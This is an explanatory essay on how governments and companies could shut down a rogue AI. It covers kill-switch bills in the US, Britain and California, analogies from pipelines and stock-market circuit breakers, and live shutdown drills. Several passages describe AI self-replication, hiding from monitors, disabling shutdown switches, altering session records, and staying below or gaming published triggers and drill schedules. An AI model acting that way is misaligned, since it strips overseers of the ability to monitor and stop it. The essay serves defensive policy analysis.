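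The bill covers companies that used more than $100 million of computing power to develop a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. This requirement addresses execution time, at least on the company's own machines.

The power to give orders depends on a "covered incident", which is any of four things happening outside structured testing:

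- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by gaining access to its own weights without permission

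Three of the four can happen before anyone is hurt, so the Secretary wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. But the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, says it lets the government act when a system "poses a credible risk". The bill's text is narrower, since a credible risk is a reason for companies to have milder measures ready but isn't enough for an order.

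The difference could delay a shutdown considerably. In the earlier example, a 1.25 percent chance of a real emergency was enough to justify a shutdown. An official who must first find that an incident has occurred would presumably need to believe this is more likely than not. If the AI hides its actions, the evidence for that finding may arrive only after the containment window has closed.

The consultation has no time limit. It could take one phone call or several days, and the two officials consulted need not agree. The reporting rule is far too slow to serve as a warning system, because a company has up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. In 15 days, a single copy of an AI that doubled every two days would become about 180 copies, and one that doubled every 12 hours would run out of machines long before the report was due. The Secretary may, however, hear of an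 incident sooner in some other way.

Once the Secretary has given an order, the bill favours speed. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. But the bill sets no deadline for the shutdown itself.

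The exemption for testing might have put the Hugging Face breach outside the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) notes that the breach began in a structured test and that the model mainly responsible was an unreleased OpenAI model. Government lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of test, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. It would be better to settle that argument before an emergency.

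The order also applies only to companies that meet the revenue test. The mid-sized firm in the Brown scenario would probably fall below it, and a stranger whose server holds a stolen copy certainly would. So the bill could speed up the narrow shutdown of a large developer's own system, but the broad shutdowns that take longest to authorise would stay about as slow as they are now.

### Proposals in the Senate, Britain and California

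Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed a simpler law. His AI Emergency Button Act, apparently Senate bill 5417, would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States and let the developer decide when to use it. The switch could make a shutdown faster to carry out, but it would not shorten the time a reluctant company takes to decide. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote, which any one senator can prevent. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that such an open-ended rule would cover search engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

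Even before Paul objected, senators didn't expect Kennedy's bill or other AI bills to move, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Representative Thomas Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to Targeted News Service. Paul's complaint has less force against the House bill, whose cost and revenue limits exclude nearly every company.

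A British proposal would go further than any of the American ones. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would allow ministers to take "last-resort powers" to shut down whole data centres. The Labour MP Alex Sobel put it forward with support from several parties. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had helped to compromise a network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. That standard is much easier to meet in time than one that requires a finding about what has happened. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and an operator could ask the High Court to cancel certain measures or order compensation.

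The amendment would also require data centres to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, give ministers secure channels for sending orders, and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, a data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming work. But the amendment may not cover a copy of an AI system that had secretly installed itself, because it applies to systems that someone has "made available" to many people in Britain or to essential services.

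The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026, and in September the government rejected calls for a kill switch. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its title from the reason given, which was that the danger would come from systems "created in the US". This is a fair objection if an AI attacks British hospitals from American machines, but a weaker one if copies are running in Britain. A minister might need a power over those copies precisely because the developer was abroad.

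In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), signed on 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told a state agency to recommend by 16 November whether the law should require a kill switch for leading AI models, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it worked. He also asked whether companies should have to report a wider range of loss-of-control incidents. The order revives an idea from a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, as Kuang (2026) recalls in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Five days after signing the order, Newsom named a group of experts to work on it.

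A federal law could limit what California does with the advice. The original version of another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding requirements for audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown | In a House committee in late November 2026; Lieu wants a vote before the end of the year |
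| AI Emergency Button Act, Senate | Require developers to install a switch and let them decide when to use it | Fast-track request blocked on 16 September 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act, House | Require developers to install a switch | Introduced on 24 September 2026 |
| Amendment NC12, Britain | Let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems | Not considered by 3 June 2026; government opposed to a kill switch in September |
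| Executive Order N-9-26, California | Ask for recommendations; no shutdown power | In force; recommendations due on 16 November 2026 |

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to start again. Lack of public support doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of American voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful systems. That support was easy to give, because the survey didn't mention who would order a shutdown or what else would go off.

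### The pipeline that stopped in an hour

Delegated authority can work fast, as it did at Colonial Pipeline, which supplies almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, a control-room employee found a ransom note on a computer. The employee told a supervisor, who ordered a stop without waiting for the chief executive, Joseph Blount. Blount later told senators that any employee could stop work for safety reasons. The shutdown began at about 5:55, and by 6:10 staff had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline were closed.

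The company took about an hour to recognise the threat and authorise the shutdown, and 15 minutes to carry it out. Restarting the pipeline took much longer. The company didn't begin until 12 May, and deliveries took several more days to return to normal. Drivers queued for petrol, and thousands of filling stations ran out, partly because people bought more than they needed.

Investigators found no evidence that the criminals had reached the systems that control the pipeline. The stop may therefore have been unnecessary, but nobody in the control room could have known that at 5:55. Colonial also had advantages that officials facing a rogue AI would lack. The ransom note was an unusually clear alert, and the company owned the whole pipeline, so it did not need to persuade anyone else to shut it down.

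### Circuit breakers on the stock market

Stock exchanges have the longest public experience of automatic triggers. American exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent in a day. Trading in all shares now pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. The thresholds are public, and nobody has to approve the halt.

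The 7 percent breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The index did not go on to fall by 13 percent on any of those days, though no one can know whether it would have done so without the halts. The breakers have also failed to halt trading when many people thought they should. On 6 May 2010, the Dow fell by about 9 percent, much of it within minutes, and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The first threshold was then 10 percent, so the fall did not trigger a halt. Regulators later lowered the threshold and added separate limits for individual shares.

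China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5 percent fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January it hit both again within half an hour of opening, reaching the second after only a minute or two of trading following the pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying it had had a "magnet effect", in which investors hurried to sell before the next halt could trap them.

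China's economy and currency were also causing alarm that week, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so the breaker probably wasn't the only cause. Still, its two limits were only two percentage points apart, while the first two American limits were six points apart. After the first halt, Chinese investors had 15 minutes to think about how close the second limit was.

A rogue AI could react to a published trigger in a similar way. If a first, mild measure announces that a full shutdown will follow in an hour, the AI has an hour in which copying itself is more urgent than staying hidden. Staff may react too, since an employee who knows that the label "severe" will halt a colleague's experiment may be tempted to choose a milder one.

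### Can an AI stay below the trigger?

An AI that knows the trigger can try not to set it off. Companies and legislators publish their rules, and models learn from published text. According to Semafor, models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch to avoid being turned off.

An AI that stays below a trigger spreads more slowly, however. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a machine sends out more than one large file a week. An AI that stays within this limit can make at most one new copy per machine per week, so its numbers double no faster than weekly. If a shutdown can handle 1,000 copies, the containment window is about ten weeks. Defenders would gain that time even if the alarm never sounded. The benefit disappears if the AI finds a way to copy itself that the alarm doesn't measure, such as downloading published weights in small pieces.

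Defenders can also publish the rule but keep some of the sensors secret. OpenAI plans to add "deception-based tripwires". A typical tripwire is a fake password left where only an intruder would look. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so an alert from it is much less likely to be false than an alert about heavy network traffic. An AI that suspects a trap can avoid every unfamiliar password, but then it also gives up some real ones.

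If an AI system can alter a sensor, as OpenAI's agents altered session records, no trigger based on that sensor will work. People therefore need the power to start a shutdown on other evidence when the trigger has not fired.

### Who else might use the switch?

A shutdown power that can be used quickly enough to stop an AI may also be open to abuse. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified. A government could use a vague power to pressure a company over an unrelated matter or to silence a service it disliked.

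Both sides can cite June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Lieu's office says the department had to "awkwardly use an export law", and argues for a clear legal power instead. A sceptic could answer that officials who stretched the export law would stretch the new power even further.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an order must be proportionate, and the Secretary must report it to Congress. But a company's first appeal goes to the same Secretary who gave the order, and the company could lose a week of business before getting an answer. A law could add an earlier check without slowing officials down by making each order expire after, say, 48 hours unless a judge extended it. The government would then have to present its evidence within two days, which might be hard if a rogue AI had falsified the records.

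The wrong people could also gain control of a shutdown mechanism. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), predict that the switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. That seems too strong for a switch that stops one company's experiments, but it is a serious possibility for one that can shut down a country's data centres. Anyone who stole the credentials could cause the damage of an attack without attacking anything else, and could take away the AI tools that defenders need.

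Requiring two people to approve each order would make theft harder, but it would take longer and fail if one of them didn't answer. Limiting each credential to a single site would also reduce the damage a thief could do with one. A broad shutdown would then need many credentials and take longer, but the stricter requirement fits the greater harm a broad mistake would do.

### Starting with small steps

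Several of these objections are much weaker if the first response causes little disruption and is easy to undo. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider a graduated framework that includes slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, and shutting it off. The framework also includes moving hospitals and other users to a backup or an earlier version of the model, which answers part of Paul's worry about doctors.

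The hourly detector in the earlier example raised about 88 false alarms in ten years. If each one set off a $50 billion shutdown, the total cost would be $4.4 trillion. Suppose instead that each alarm pauses one company's experiments while staff check it, which costs $100,000, and that staff can't rule out five of the 88. If each of those five closes a data centre for a day, at $10 million each, the total is just under $60 million. These prices are invented, but the gap is so large that the second approach would still cost less even if they were far off.

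A cheap first step also justifies a much more sensitive trigger. If a pause costs $100,000 and has an 80 percent chance of averting a $50 million loss, it is worth ordering even when the chance that the alert is real is only 0.25 percent. A company could then accept 399 needless pauses for every justified one, which no government could do with its power grid. An adversary would also achieve less by staging false alarms, because each one would take the defenders an afternoon's work and give them something to investigate.

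Cutting a system's outgoing connections is probably the best first step against replication. This stops the AI from sending its weights elsewhere, and staff can restore the connections within minutes if the alert was false. Slowing the AI's answers is less useful, because it leaves those connections open and may reveal that someone is watching.

Escalating in small steps takes time, however. If responders spend an hour on each of three steps before ordering a full shutdown, an AI that doubles every hour will have eight times as many copies by then. The rules therefore also need to name the signs that justify skipping the early steps. A working copy of the weights on a stranger's server is an obvious one, since pausing an experiment at the developer's office would no longer stop the AI. The plan would have to list the switches for such cases, and their owners, beforehand. Feldgoise and colleagues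 expect that stopping an AI that has escaped without its developer's knowledge will require a combination of broader switches and more coordination, which is hard to arrange for the first time during an emergency.

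## What can shutdown drills achieve?

Practising a shutdown avoids having to arrange one for the first time during an emergency, and can save hours between an alert and the machines going off. However, many drills never switch anything off, so they don't test whether an order to shut down can be carried out.

### Discussions, communication tests and live shutdowns

In a discussion exercise, or tabletop exercise, people say what they would do as an organiser reveals a scenario. In a communication test, they send a practice alert or order over the real channels and see who answers. In a live shutdown, they switch off real machines or links.

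| Exercise | What it can measure | How it can shorten the response |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | No part of the response time reliably, because the organiser controls the clock | People discover missing powers and disputed responsibilities in advance |
| Communication test | Time to reach the person who decides, and to get an order to the person who acts | People replace dead phone numbers and name deputies |
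| Live shutdown | Execution time, and authorisation time if it starts with an alert | Staff find machines, switches and backup supplies that the plan left out |

None of these exercises measures how long an AI goes unnoticed before the first alert. A discussion-based exercise can also make a shutdown look easier than it is. In the Robot Insurgency exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, players could recommend isolating a data centre without anyone having to find the right building.

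### Exercises for AI so far

Britain's proposed amendment NC12 would require data centres to hold regular emergency exercises so that they could safely receive and carry out a shutdown order. The text published by UK Parliament would make it an offence to ignore this duty, but leaves the details to later regulations. A yearly phone call would test whether an operator can receive an order, but testing whether it can carry one out would require a live shutdown.

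The amendment would also require secure channels for these orders. An operator has to know that an order is genuine, because someone could easily cause an outage with a forged one. A communication test should therefore measure how long the operator takes to verify an order as well as to answer it.

A drill that ends when the power goes off leaves out the review that the amendment would require before a restart. OpenAI's failed restart in July 2026 shows why that stage needs practice too. The government had not endorsed the amendment when Computer Weekly published *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, and the clause is unlikely to become law soon because the government opposes a kill switch.

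Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers write clear escalation protocols, which set out who must be told about a problem and when, and hold regular training exercises to make sure the protocols work. These exercises would cover an earlier stage than the British ones, which would start with a minister's order. A joint exercise could also test the step in between, when a developer has to convince officials that its AI is out of control.

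Discussion exercises about AI emergencies are fairly common. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that a US federal agency held one at Microsoft's offices in Virginia in June 2024, with OpenAI and Nvidia taking part. It dealt with a cyberattack on an AI system rather than an escaped AI. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes exercises whose participants wanted escalation thresholds and communication channels agreed in advance.

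AI companies hold exercises too. Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 included incident readiness exercises, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025). *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that leading companies were preparing for the aftermath of a disaster. Their scenarios included a rogue AI that disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*.

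As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of any AI laboratory, data centre operator or government holding a live drill to shut down a rogue AI. Some may have held one privately, and a company that found its shutdown was slow would have little reason to publish the result. The best evidence of how long a shutdown takes therefore still comes from OpenAI's real one in July, which took ten days.

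In May 2026, the software company ServiceNow demonstrated its kill switch for AI agents on stage, using a simulated alert (Fortune, 2026). This sales demonstration tested only a small part of the shutdown process. It showed that the switch exists, but not how long a tired employee would take to use it.

The other was a trial at a London data centre over five days in December 2025. Software adjusted the electricity use of 96 GPUs in response to signals from the grid, according to Electrical Review's *UK-first AI grid trial cuts London data centre power demand* (2026). *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) reports that the software cut power by up to 40 percent in less than a minute. So operators can control and time the power use of real AI hardware precisely. But the trial was designed to keep the important work running, and a rogue AI could keep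 running on the remaining 60 percent.

### How other fields practise

GridEx is a security exercise for the North American power grid, held every two years by an arm of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). More than 370 organisations took part on 18 and 19 November 2025, and a discussion exercise followed on the 20th. Participants used simulators or worked on paper to respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks, so the exercise didn't cut anyone's power or damage any equipment.

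The exercise did include separate communication tests. PJM, the grid operator that coped with the two data centre disturbances in Virginia, scheduled a two-hour test of its phones for 3 November and a test of its mass notifications for 10 November (PJM, 2025). If a phone line failed, staff would have a week or two to fix it before the main exercise.

GridEx also exposed a legal problem, in a scenario where drones attacked equipment at a nuclear power station. Utility Dive reports that participants had received different guidance from government agencies about which laws applied and which technology they could use. NERC says that utilities can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, which is often too late. An exercise about a rogue AI might reveal similar gaps in the law on cutting off a data centre, but legislators would still have to close them.

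The number of organisations taking part in GridEx rose by 48 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). This shows growing interest in the exercise, but not whether anyone now responds faster. The next exercise is due in 2027. Two years is a long time between exercises for a plan against AI, since models in the Palisade tests became far better at replication within nine months.

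Since 2006 Google has deliberately broken its own working systems in disaster recovery tests, known as DiRT. In some years the tests have lasted several days and involved the whole company. Kripa Krishnan, who managed the programme, described one test in a 2012 article. A data centre had to run on its generators for a long time, and staff had to buy more diesel without help from headquarters. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where to find it, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

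*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes another test, in which a Google team blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find out what depended on it. Within minutes, users inside and outside the company lost access to important services. The team stopped the test at once, but its method for undoing the change failed, and it had to restore access by another route, which it did within an hour. Google then fixed the faulty software and began requiring teams to test their method for undoing a change before any large test.

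These accounts describe faults that Google found and repaired, but give no overall figure for how much faster its staff became. They are still good evidence that live tests reveal problems a discussion would miss, because everyone in a meeting would have agreed that the spending procedure existed and that the database change was reversible.

Russia has tested shutdowns on a much larger scale. A law that took effect in 2019 requires network operators to install state-controlled filtering equipment and take part in exercises. In December 2019, officials announced a successful test and said ordinary users had noticed nothing. The Russian newspaper RBC reported that tests in June and July 2021 included physically disconnecting Russia from the global internet, but did not report how long the disconnection lasted.

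The effects were easier to see in December 2024, when people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to YouTube, WhatsApp, Telegram and other foreign services for about a day. Some Russian services reportedly failed too, and many tools for getting around blocks didn't work. The tests suggest that a government can cut a region's foreign connections if it has prepared the law and the equipment years ahead. There are no public figures on how quickly the connections were cut after the order, or on whether later tests were faster. A rogue AI inside the region could have kept spreading over domestic links.

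### A drill for one data centre

A useful live drill could be much smaller than Russia's. Suppose an operator sets aside one hall with 1,000 GPU servers and moves customers' work elsewhere. An outside observer installs a harmless marker program on 300 of the servers, which sends a signal from each one every second to a receiver in another building. The staff know a drill will happen that month, but not when. The observer starts the drill with a practice alert and takes four measurements.

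| Measurement | How to take it | How it could come out too favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to order | From the practice alert until someone with authority orders the hall off | The drill takes place on a weekday morning |
| Order to power-off | From the order until the last server has no power from the grid, batteries or generators | The clock stops when grid power stops |
| Share of machines reached | Servers that went off, divided by all servers in the hall | The count covers only servers on the operator's own list |
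| Time to safe restart | From power-off until staff have inspected the servers and normal work resumes | Staff skip the inspection |

The observer should choose the 300 servers from an independent survey of the hall, because a forgotten server would be a good hiding place for an AI. If the markers on all 300 go silent, the observer can be about 95 percent confident that the shutdown missed fewer than 1 percent of the servers. A marker also goes silent if only the network fails, so the observer needs power meters as well.

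Including backup power may be the hardest part of the drill. Data centre staff regularly practise keeping computers on when the grid fails, but here they would have to stop the generators and disconnect the batteries, possibly overriding automatic systems designed to keep the power on.

If a first drill took three hours from alert to order and five hours from order to power-off, and practice cut these to 30 minutes and one hour, the operator would save six and a half hours. In that time, the number of copies of an AI would grow about 90-fold if it doubled every hour, or about 1.5-fold if it doubled every 12 hours. If recognition took eleven and a half days, as it arguably did at OpenAI, the saving would be only about 2 percent of that delay.

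Drills might also make officials less reluctant to order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise one when they know that the harm will be manageable. A drill in which a hall restarts safely after six hours is better evidence of that than a written plan. If the hall fails to restart, officials will hesitate more next time, with good reason.

### What practice can't fix

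A 12-hour live drill in a hall of 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each would cost about $380,000 in lost rent at $4 an hour per GPU, about the highest rate in the Palisade experiments. An accident could cost more. A 5 percent chance of causing a $10 million outage would add $500,000 to the drill's expected cost. These figures are invented, but Google's database test shows that the risk is real even for experienced engineers. Starting with a single rack would reduce the risk, as would testing the restart first.

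Announcing a drill in advance makes it safer but also makes the results look better. PJM told participants in June the dates of its November exercise, which it scheduled for 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on a Tuesday and Wednesday. All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends. If an observer chose the hour at random, about three quarters of drills would fall outside a 40-hour working week. Customers such as hospitals would still need a warning, and the observer would need the power to call off the drill.

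Frequent surprise drills could teach staff to assume that alerts are drills. With one drill a month and one real emergency in ten years, fewer than 1 percent of alerts would be real. This does little harm if staff have to respond to every alert in the same way, which is practical when the response is to disconnect one hall but not when it is to cut power nationwide.

A real attack could also come during a drill. On 11 September 2001, American air defence staff were taking part in a large exercise when they heard about the first hijacking, and one of them asked whether it was real. The 9/11 Commission found that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because more people were on duty. This is reassuring about human attackers, but an AI that had read the drill's schedule might choose that day to act, since staff would expect strange alerts.

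A shutdown mechanism that works well in drills is also a better target for attackers. More people know how to use it, and an AI running elsewhere in the building might learn which machines stay on. Gruetzemacher proposes that an automatic shutdown mechanism disconnect the system if someone tampers with it. This would stop an AI from disabling the switch to prevent a shutdown, but anyone who could damage the switch could also cause an outage.

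Drills help least with recognising an unfamiliar danger. A drill that starts with a clear alert doesn't test the judgement that went wrong at OpenAI on 27 June. Organisers could mix ambiguous evidence of a rogue AI with harmless alerts, then count how many real problems staff missed and how many harmless runs they stopped. METR did something similar with automatic monitoring when it spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system. It found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to Axios. But organisers can only test for behaviour they have thought of, and in June few people at OpenAI would have thought to include a message board for agents.
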